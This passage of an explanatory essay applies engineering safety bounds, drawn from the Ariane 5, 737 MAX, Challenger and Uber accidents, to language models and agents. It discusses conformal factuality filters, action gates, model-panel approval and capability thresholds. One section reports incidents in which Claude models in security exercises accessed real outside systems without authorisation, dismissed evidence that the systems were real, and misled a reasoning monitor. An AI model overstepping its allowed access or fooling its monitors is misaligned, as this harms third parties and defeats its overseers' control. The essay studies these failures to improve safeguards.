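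The conversion served no purpose by then. It was part of a function that aligns the unit before lift-off. Ariane 4 kept that function running for a while in case of a late hold in the countdown, but Ariane 5 did not need this. The function would have stopped by itself about ten seconds later.

The bound on horizontal speed therefore held for the old rocket but not for Ariane 5. A second bound was missing, since nothing made the main computer reject data that did not describe the flight. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found that the project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit on it. A ground test with simulated acceleration would have exposed the fault. Simulations of the complete flight used the right trajectory, but with a software model in place of the real unit.

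### The 737 MAX: a limit enlarged after its assessment

Boeing's 737 MAX had a control function called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. False sensor readings activated it repeatedly on one flight in October 2018 and another in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

MCAS was first designed for high-speed manoeuvres and could move the tail by at most 0.6°. Boeing later extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5°. The Indonesian accident report, quoted in the Anchorage Daily News article *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019), found that the higher limit allowed much more movement than the original safety assessment had specified.

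JATR, an international panel of aviation authorities, reviewed the aircraft's certification in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). It found that Boeing had not consistently updated the safety assessments as MCAS changed. The design also reused data and assumptions from an earlier aircraft without enough checking and without adding margins.

MCAS moved the tail by 0.27° per second, so it would reach the old limit and stop after 2.2 seconds, whatever the pilots did. Reaching the new, larger limit took over nine seconds, so the safety argument now relied on the pilots responding correctly within four seconds, when the tail would have moved about 1.1°. JATR found no studies that supported the official guidance behind the four-second figure. It cited NASA research in which airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event.

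The 2.5° limit also applied to each activation separately, so two uncorrected activations could move the tail by 5°. The FAA (2022) lists repeated commands after a reset among the safety issues it reviewed, along with the reliance on a single sensor. Boeing had classed an unintended activation as a "major" hazard, which ranks below two more serious classes. According to AirlineRatings, investigators noted that Boeing therefore did not test the full 2.5° or repeated activations in a simulator.

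Another part of the assessment did treat an MCAS failure as "hazardous", which required a probability of at most 1 in 10 million. Boeing multiplied the probability of a failure by a 1 in 1,000 probability that the aircraft would be in a particular part of its flight envelope (its range of speeds and manoeuvres), so MCAS itself could have a failure probability as high as 1 in 10,000. JATR objected that the 1 in 1,000 figure was meant for choosing test flights, not for calculating failure probabilities.

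The 0.6° bound no longer held, the four-second bound on the pilots' response was wrong, and there was no bound on the total movement from repeated activations.

### Challenger: a safety factor based on damage

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986 after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal the joint. On earlier flights, gas had eroded some of these rings up to a third of the way through their radius. In tests, a ring failed only when engineers cut it one full radius deep, and NASA officials inferred a safety factor of three.

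The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission that investigated the accident, rejected this in an appendix to its report. The rings were not designed to erode, so any erosion showed that something was wrong. He compared them to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The bridge has no safety factor, even though it has not collapsed, because the design did not allow for any crack.

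The officials had only the worst damage seen so far, not a bound on the expected load, and they did not understand why the damage varied. They also used a formula to predict the depth of erosion, but Feynman pointed out that some of the data it was fitted to showed twice the erosion it predicted. Because of that error alone, erosion predicted to reach a third of the radius could reach two thirds.

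The record also came from launches on warmer days. The commission found signs of heat damage to the O-rings on only four of the 21 launches at 61°F (16°C) or above, but on every launch below that temperature. Challenger took off at 36°F (2°C), 15°F colder than any launch before it. Cold rubber is slower to spring back and close a gap. There was therefore no bound on erosion, although the factor of three made it look as if there was.

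### The Uber crash: a prediction that kept starting again

In the 2018 Uber crash, the car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software kept changing her label. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the software predicted an object's path from its label and previous positions. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions and treated the object as newly detected.

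When the software labelled the pedestrian "other", it treated her as stationary. When it labelled her a vehicle or bicycle, it sometimes predicted that she would continue along her lane. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and it made no allowance for pedestrians crossing the road away from a crossing. It detected that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact. A car travelling at 20 m/s covers 24 m in that time, little more than half its stopping distance in the braking example.

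In terms of contracts, the path predictor assumed that labels would stay the same long enough to establish a direction, but the classifier did not guarantee this. The system had no bound on where the object could be a few seconds later if its label was wrong. A rough bound would be enough. Someone walking at 2 m/s can cover 11 m in 5.6 seconds, about the width of three lanes, so a cautious predictor would have included the car's lane among the possible positions from the start. It would also have made the car slow down for many people who were not going to cross.

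The designers had already tried to prevent needless braking. When the software detected an emergency, it held back hard braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms. Uber had also switched off the car's original emergency brake while its own software was driving. Both decisions relied on the human operator to watch the road, but she was looking at her phone.

### Would better contracts have prevented these accidents?

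Jézéquel and Meyer think a contract would probably have prevented the Ariane 5 failure. The 16-bit restriction appeared in an obscure part of a document but not in the code. If the code had included it as a precondition, they argue, any competent quality team would have checked every use of the code against it and found that the new rocket violated it. They do not blame management, since systematic procedures for documentation and validation were in place.

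Their argument is much stronger for checks before the flight than for checks during it. A violated precondition raises an exception, and the specification required the unit to shut down after any exception, so a check in flight could have caused the same loss. But to check before the flight, reviewers would have needed the trajectory, which the partners had left out of the specification.

Le Lann therefore disputes that this was a software error. In his view, the engineers failed to record the conditions in which the rocket would operate and to derive the required size of each variable from them. He proposes a broader contract, in which engineers prove, before anyone writes software, that the whole system meets its requirements if every module meets its specification.

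Nancy Leveson, who also co-ran the experiment on independently written programs, goes further. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that safety is a property of the whole system, including the people and organisations that build, operate and regulate it. Accidents happen when that system fails to enforce the necessary constraints, even if no component fails. One of her examples is Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft lost in 1999. Engineers knew that its legs could produce a brief false signal as they unfolded. The software probably treated such a signal as a landing and shut down the engines too early.

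A complete set of contracts would cover that case, since the software assumed a clean signal and the legs did not guarantee one. Leveson's stronger point is that organisations under time and cost pressure gradually stop enforcing constraints they have already written down. Challenger is the clearest example. On the evening before the launch, the booster manufacturer's engineers recommended not launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature they had experience with. Their managers overruled them after NASA objected.

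The 737 MAX also supports her view. JATR reported signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who approved parts of the design on the FAA's behalf. About 1,500 people worked in that part of Boeing, overseen by an FAA office of 45. The US transport department's inspector general found that Boeing had not submitted certification documents on the changes to MCAS. According to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021), FAA flight-test staff knew MCAS had become more powerful, but key certification engineers said they did not. In the Uber case, the NTSB named the operator's distraction as the immediate cause and the company's inadequate safety culture as a contributing cause.

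However, organisational explanations are hard to test, because investigators who look for pressure and poor communication after an accident will find some in almost any large organisation, including many whose products are safe. Boeing and the FAA had also followed the established certification process, according to the inspector general's findings as reported by HSToday. JATR found that the rule for modified aircraft worked for individual changes but did not adequately address their cumulative effects.

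Contracts could help with that weakness. If every analysis that relied on the 0.6° limit had named it as an assumption, a computer could have marked them all as invalid when the limit rose to 2.5°, and engineers would have had to repeat them. This would not necessarily have led to a safer design, because the engineers might still have accepted the four-second response time, which official guidance supported.

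The evidence for contracts is therefore strongest for Ariane 5, where comparing two known numbers would have revealed the problem. It is weakest for Challenger, where engineers had identified the right assumption but lacked the authority to stop the launch. Both the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board and JATR recommended changing who reviews a design as well as what the documents contain. The Board wanted outside reviewers to examine the substance of each argument instead of confirming that someone had done the checks. JATR wanted manufacturers to have safety staff who are independent of the designers and have the authority to influence the design. Written contracts would give such reviewers a list of assumptions to check.

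## Can language models and agents be given usable bounds?

A bound helps a dependent system only if someone can work out what an error of a given size would do. If a radar may overestimate a gap by up to 3 m, the brake controller can act 3 m earlier. A margin for text can't be stated in words or characters, because the size of a change doesn't determine its effect. Changing "take 5 mg" to "take 50 mg" in a patient leaflet adds one character and might kill a patient, while rewriting the whole leaflet might change nothing that matters.

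Language models also accept any text as input, including web pages and emails from strangers, so nobody can list all the conditions they will meet. Developers replace them often. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, note that a company may build its product on another developer's model and have no control over when that model changes. If the model changes every month, showing that each version fails less than 1% of the time takes about 3,600 checked answers a year, all without a failure.

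So researchers and developers have instead tried to bound the share of answers that contain a false statement, the actions an agent can take, and the capabilities or risk of the model as a whole.

### Removing doubtful claims

Conformal prediction can put a bound around a predicted number, but a paragraph has no plus or minus. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, found a substitute. An answer that says less is compatible with more possible truths, just as a wider interval contains more possible values. "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" is safer than a sentence that also names the farm, and an empty answer cannot be false. Their method shortens answers until few enough contain an error:

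1. A language model answers a question, and a second prompt splits the answer into separate claims.
2. The system scores each claim. The most promising score comes from asking the question five more times and counting how many of the new answers contain the claim.
3. For a set of calibration answers, people label each claim true or false. The researchers record the lowest cut-off that would have removed every false claim from each answer.
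4. They sort these cut-offs and choose one with the same formula that conformal prediction uses for errors in numbers.
5. The system removes all claims below the chosen cut-off from each new answer and joins the rest into readable text.

If an answer contains a false claim that also appears in three of the five repeats, the cut-off for that answer must be above three, so the filter also removes any true claims that appear three times or fewer. With 49 calibration answers and a target of 80%, the system uses the 40th smallest cut-off. If new questions come from the same source as the old ones, on average at least 80% of the filtered answers to them will contain no false claim.

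Mohri and Hashimoto tested this on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three collections. They labelled the claims themselves because they had found extensive errors in crowd-workers' labels from earlier research.

| Task | Answers without a false claim, before | After | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short biographies | About 25% | About 80% | About half |
| Questions people typed into Google | About 75% | About 90% | About a quarter |
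| Mathematics problems | About 75% | About 90% | About a tenth |

The guarantee was checked by splitting each set of answers in half 1,000 times, choosing the cut-off on one half and testing it on the other. The results were close to the target on average, but their standard deviation across splits was about 9 percentage points. A company that calibrated the filter once, on so few answers, could easily aim for 80% and get 70%.

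Filtering removed more of the content from answers to medical questions. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, used 2,354 calibration answers and a target of 90%. The filter kept 24% of the claims on average, or 39% when they combined four scores in the best way they could find. In one example, GPT-3.5 wrote a short paragraph on how often people need a shingles vaccine, and the filter removed nearly all of it.

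Cherian and colleagues therefore also let the guaranteed probability vary. Their method is designed to keep at least 70% of the claims in each answer, and it reports the probability that the remaining text is free of errors. For the shingles answer, it kept almost everything and reported 63%. Most of the reported probabilities lay between 50% and 85%, and they matched how often the remaining text was free of errors. As with WAAS, a dependent system can compare the reported figure with what its task requires; 63% might be enough for a search assistant, but a program that fills prescriptions should require more.

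### What the filter's guarantee leaves out

Like other conformal bounds, this guarantee holds only on average across questions. Cherian and colleagues found that filtered biographies were less reliable for people about whom the model had probably seen little text during training. The remedy is again for developers to name groups in advance, such as medical specialities, and provide a guarantee for each.

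Changes in the answers can also break the guarantee. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) studied systems that look up documents before they answer. The researchers replaced some true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones, and the share of correct answers fell sharply below the target. Setting a much stricter target recovered some of the loss, but the filter then removed much of the useful text. This matters for any system that reads web pages, because whoever writes a page can plant false claims in it.

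The last step, joining the remaining claims, can reintroduce errors. Mohri and Hashimoto's proof assumes that joining neither adds nor removes a claim, but a language model usually does the joining. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) warns that the model may invent claims when it does this, and proposes calibrating how the model generates whole answers instead of splitting them into claims afterwards.

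The guarantee also depends on who judges what is true. Mohri and Hashimoto note that it holds for any judge, whether an expert or an automated fact-checker, so it bounds disagreement with that judge. Calibration sets are also often small. One experiment in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used 60 questions, and the study's targets included 95%. Even if all 60 had been used for calibration, the third-highest value would set the 95% cut-off.

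A more basic problem is that the method treats shorter answers as safer. If the filter removes "do not take this with alcohol" from a correct answer about a medicine, every remaining claim is still true, but the answer is more dangerous. The method bounds false statements, which are only one way text can cause harm.

Filtered answers are therefore usable when a person reads them and can look up what is missing. They are much less suitable for a program that acts on many of them automatically, because the chance of at least one error grows with the number of answers.

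### Limits on what an agent may do

Agents, which are language models that act through software, can cause harm without making any false statement. But computers can count and block actions far more easily than they can judge text. A payment service that refuses everything beyond a total of €500 bounds an agent's spending, whichever model controls the agent. An agent whose account can only read files can't delete them. If the agent needs to delete files, the system can keep copies for 30 days, so that a mistake does lasting harm only if nobody notices it within that time. An approval gate holds an action until a person or another program accepts it.

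Engineers have to word such limits carefully. A cap of €50 per purchase does not limit total spending, just as the 737 MAX's limit of 2.5° per activation did not limit the total movement. A spending limit also doesn't restrict other actions, so an agent that cannot spend money may still be able to send a customer's file to a stranger.

*GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for engineering and operations that relies on written limits throughout. Learned models propose and rank actions. A conventional rules engine compares each important action, and its predicted effect, with hard limits on quantities such as temperature. No advantage elsewhere can outweigh a violation of a hard limit. An established physics program or a similar trusted reference then confirms the result. Language models only translate people's requests into a form the system can check and help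 people review the evidence. They never make consequential decisions because, the paper argues, a model's confidence is least reliable in conditions it has never encountered.

The rules engine is designed to block any action that breaks a written limit, provided that the action cannot bypass the engine and the engine's information is correct. This design does not guarantee that the list of limits is complete or that the predicted effects are accurate. The system is also only partly built. Grosvenor and colleagues report measurements for aerodynamic simulation and for tracking objects in orbit, but the gate for controlling a nuclear reactor is a research target, and not every agent has the planned check for unfamiliar inputs.

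The main evidence offered for the rules engine comes from an earlier version. Switching the rules off lowered a measure of simulation grid quality from 98% to 85% across 312 aircraft surfaces. This shows that the rules improve the work, but not how many dangerous actions they stop.

### When a written rule is not enough

Some actions are dangerous only in context. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of a database agent with permission to delete old backups. It misreads a folder's name and deletes the only backup that could restore the data. The command is valid and the agent is allowed to give it, so a simple permission check doesn't stop it. A person might notice the mistake, but He and Yu expect reviewers who see dozens of harmless requests an hour to approve some requests carelessly.

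Their alternative is a panel of language models. The agent cannot change anything itself. It submits a structured proposal, which names the resource, the operation and the conditions that must still hold afterwards, together with the evidence it used. The system first calculates a score from 0 to 1 for how serious the consequences could be:

R = 1 − (1 − R₀)(1 − ηU), where R₀ = max(B × P, γI, λD)

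B is the share of the infrastructure that the change affects, P the level of privilege it needs, I how hard it is to reverse, D the sensitivity of the data and U the uncertainty in the evidence. The operators choose the weights γ, λ and η. Suppose γ is 0.8 and a deletion cannot be reversed, so I is 1. R₀ is then at least 0.8, even if the deletion affects only one small folder. If the evidence is old, so that U is 0.5, and η is also 0.5, R rises to 0.85. If the system keeps a copy, so that I is only 0.1, and the other terms are smaller still, R falls to 0.31 and the deletion needs less scrutiny.

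A higher score requires more approval and a more varied panel. The experiments used panels of two, four or seven members with different models and roles, such as security auditor or backup specialist. The system weights each vote by the member's past reliability, and members in certain critical roles can veto a change. A separate gate carries out the change only after verifying that the votes are validly signed, come from exactly the panel the rules select, and apply to this exact proposal and the current state of the system.

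He and Yu prove that no change can take effect without these votes, assuming that the gate is the only way to make changes and that nobody has stolen its keys. They estimate, but do not prove, that an approved change is safe, because that depends on how often the panel's members are wrong, and above all on how often they are wrong together.

| | Semantic Quorum Assurance | GURU |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed, if nothing bypasses the gate | Every change has valid votes from the right panel | Every action respects the written limits, as far as the gate's information is correct |
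| Depends on calibration or other evidence | Whether the panel recognises unsafe changes | Whether the limits cover every danger and the predictions are accurate |
| Still missing | Tests on real changes to working systems | The reactor gate, and a check for unfamiliar inputs on every agent |

He and Yu wrote 500 artificial scenarios to estimate the panel's reliability and used 100 of them for calibration. The other 400 included 250 safe and 120 unsafe changes, and every method judged each of these changes five times.

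| Method | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The agent checks its own proposal | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel that uses one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Varied panel | 0.3% | 3.1% |

A panel of identical models was no better than an agent checking itself, which fits the evidence that separately written programs can fail on the same inputs. In a simulation by He and Yu, the varied panel's rate of unsafe approvals was 0.1% when its members' mistakes were independent and 8.4% when they were fully correlated.

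The 0.3% figure comes from two approvals in 600 trials, but the trials repeat only 120 unsafe scenarios. If both approvals came from the same scenario, the panel failed on one scenario in 120, and the 95% upper limit on its failure rate for new scenarios of this kind is about 4%. Repeated attempts also raise the risk, as they do for other guards that judge one proposal at a time. If the panel's errors are independent, the chance that it approves at least one of 100 unsafe proposals is 26%.

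The fixed rules did badly in the experiment because they saw only the request and not the surrounding evidence, so their results are also limited evidence against rules in general. He and Yu used exact tests, such as whether the change would remove the last usable backup, to decide which scenarios were unsafe, and then checked the labels by hand. A conventional guard with the same tests and the same information would have caught nearly all the unsafe scenarios.

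This suggests that a rules engine should enforce any condition engineers can write down, because the engine's reliability does not depend on which models agree. A panel is useful for the remaining dangers, as long as operators measure its errors again whenever a model changes. He and Yu describe these measurements as valid only for a limited time.

### A limit that did not exist

A limit gives no protection if engineers believe it is in place when it is not. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four such cases. Anthropic's Claude models were taking part in security exercises that required them to find hidden information on a fictional target. The models were told that they had no internet access, but not which systems were part of the exercise. A mistake in the set-up had left the connection open, and the models gained unauthorised access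 to real systems belonging to other organisations.

The instructions described a limit that did not exist. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. A short conventional program that tried to open a public web page from inside the exercise would probably have revealed the mistake before any model started work.

The models' own behaviour did not make up for the missing limit. Anthropic concluded that they pursued their task recklessly and tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real. One model stopped when it realised the systems were real, but it usually carried on when the researchers reran it from earlier points in the same exercise.

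The incidents also show that an average can be a poor guide to the risk in a particular situation. Anthropic found the first three by searching about 141,000 records of exercises in which a model might have reached the internet. Those three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. In a later simulation of an exercise with no permitted solution, Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. For two newer models, the figure was about 30%.

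Anthropic then checked which of its monitors would have caught the incidents. Its newest monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour. Another kind, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the most serious case because it accepted the model's reasoning that the systems were simulated. This kind of monitor fails one of the conditions for a guard that works with any generator, because it relaxes its check based on unverified information from the system it checks.

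A limit is sometimes left out on purpose. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access in a separate test, and the model took unauthorised actions there too. When a task needs an open connection, engineers can't cut it, so they have to limit individual actions or show that the model itself behaves well.

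### Thresholds for dangerous capabilities

Some harms are so severe that developers want to act before a model can cause them. They test what a model can do and decide in advance which results will make them add safeguards or delay a release.

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes an early example, Google DeepMind's 2024 framework. The framework defined "critical capability levels" for autonomy, biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI research, above which a model might pose a heightened risk without further safeguards. Early-warning tests were supposed to raise an alarm before a model reached these levels, so that researchers had time to prepare. The gap between the alarm and the critical level has to be wide enough to allow for improvements the model may make between rounds of tests, abilities the testers may fail to bring out, and better tools users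 may later give it.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes such a distance. Developers can sign this voluntary code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Measure 4.1 of its safety and security chapter covers systemic risks, which are large-scale risks from the most capable models. For each one, developers normally define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They then judge whether the risk is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin".

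The margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and allow for uncertainty about the sources of the risk, the assessment and the safeguards. The Code's examples include capabilities that improve after the assessment, tests that underestimate a model and people who get round its safeguards. It also mentions the historical accuracy of similar assessments. But the measure contains no number or formula, so two developers could both comply while using very different margins.

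No developer seems to have published a margin derived from measured uncertainty. The Code's mention of historical accuracy suggests a way to derive one. Suppose experts judge that a model becomes dangerous when it scores 60% on a certain test. For 19 earlier models, the developer compares its own score before release with the highest score anyone obtained from the same model within a year. If the largest increase was 15 points, then by the reasoning behind conformal prediction, there is a 95% chance that the next model's increase will be no larger. The developer should therefore act when its own score for that model reaches 45%. Like the radar's 3 m, the 15 points are a bound, and the developer would have to add a margin for mistakes in the calculation itself.

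Such mistakes would be easy to make. The calculation assumes that the next model will resemble the earlier ones, which fails if the tools people build around models improve faster every year. It also doesn't establish whether 60% is the right danger level, because a test score, like text, has no fixed relationship to harm. Some gaps are also hard to express as points on a test. Anthropic says its checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as that in the four incidents, because it had never tested models on an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real.

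### Does engineering practice transfer?

McDermid and colleagues, who work on safety engineering at the University of York, argue that much of it does. Their main point is that risk depends on use. A humanoid robot in a care home may hurt a frail resident, so engineers limit the force it can apply. In a factory it mainly endangers maintenance staff, who must be able to switch it off before they approach. A capability test of a general model cannot distinguish between such cases. Once a model has a particular job, such as planning a ship's route, engineers can ask what would cause harm and add safeguards to prevent it.

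McDermid and colleagues call highly questionable the suggestion that a trusted AI adviser could one day confirm the safety of other AI systems, since two models that learned from the same data may miss the same problems. They also note that safety engineers may aim for one unsafe failure in a million operations, while prompts meant to bypass models' restrictions succeeded in tens of percent of cases in the tests they reviewed. In their view, whether this is unacceptable depends on what the model is used for.

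The argument against usable bounds is that language models don't fit what safety cases normally assume. Lee and colleagues note that an aircraft's safety case describes a system with a written specification, known ways of failing and a design that stays the same until the next approval. Developers discover a language model's capabilities only after training it. They often have no correct answer to compare its output with, so they argue that the model is no worse than an existing system, which may never have been shown to be safe. Lee and colleagues would still keep safety cases but have developers update them continually with new tests and incidents.

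Another objection is that such an argument may not provide enough confidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines part of an argument that a model could not give criminals significant help with cyberattacks. This part has seven components, which must all be true. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a developer would need to be 99.3% confident in each component, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. If a complete argument had 70 such components, the figure would be 99.93%. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone can be so sure of claims about future events. Separate arguments for the same conclusion, or a more modest claim, might help. They add that AI developers have no standard for how much assurance is enough, whereas aircraft software developers have DO-178C.

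In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) treat three problems as unsolved: how to choose risk criteria, how to estimate likelihoods and how to decide what risk to accept. They also warn that some practices emerging in AI companies may undermine established risk management.

These objections are stronger against a bound on everything a general model might do than against a bound on one product. The guard on a ship's route planner can check each route against the depth of the water, whatever else the model can do. But this check only keeps the ship from running aground. No guard on a single product can stop someone who steals the model from using it for something else, so thresholds for dangerous capabilities still have a purpose.

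Developers could help settle how far the practice transfers by publishing bounds that outsiders could prove wrong. Before each release, they could state a score that they are 95% confident nobody will get the model to exceed within a year. If each bound had a 95% chance of holding, about one in 20 should fail. If the outcomes were also independent, the chance of five or more failures in 20 would be about 1 in 400, so five failures would be strong evidence that the bounds were too low.

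Operators could test a gate for agents as engineers test other guards, by running it on real proposals while people keep the final decision. They could continue the test through several changes of model. For filtered text, researchers could calibrate the filter on some subjects, then test it on other subjects and on questions from later months. If coverage stays near the target, the filter can still be used when the subject or time period changes; otherwise, each new use needs its own labelled answers.
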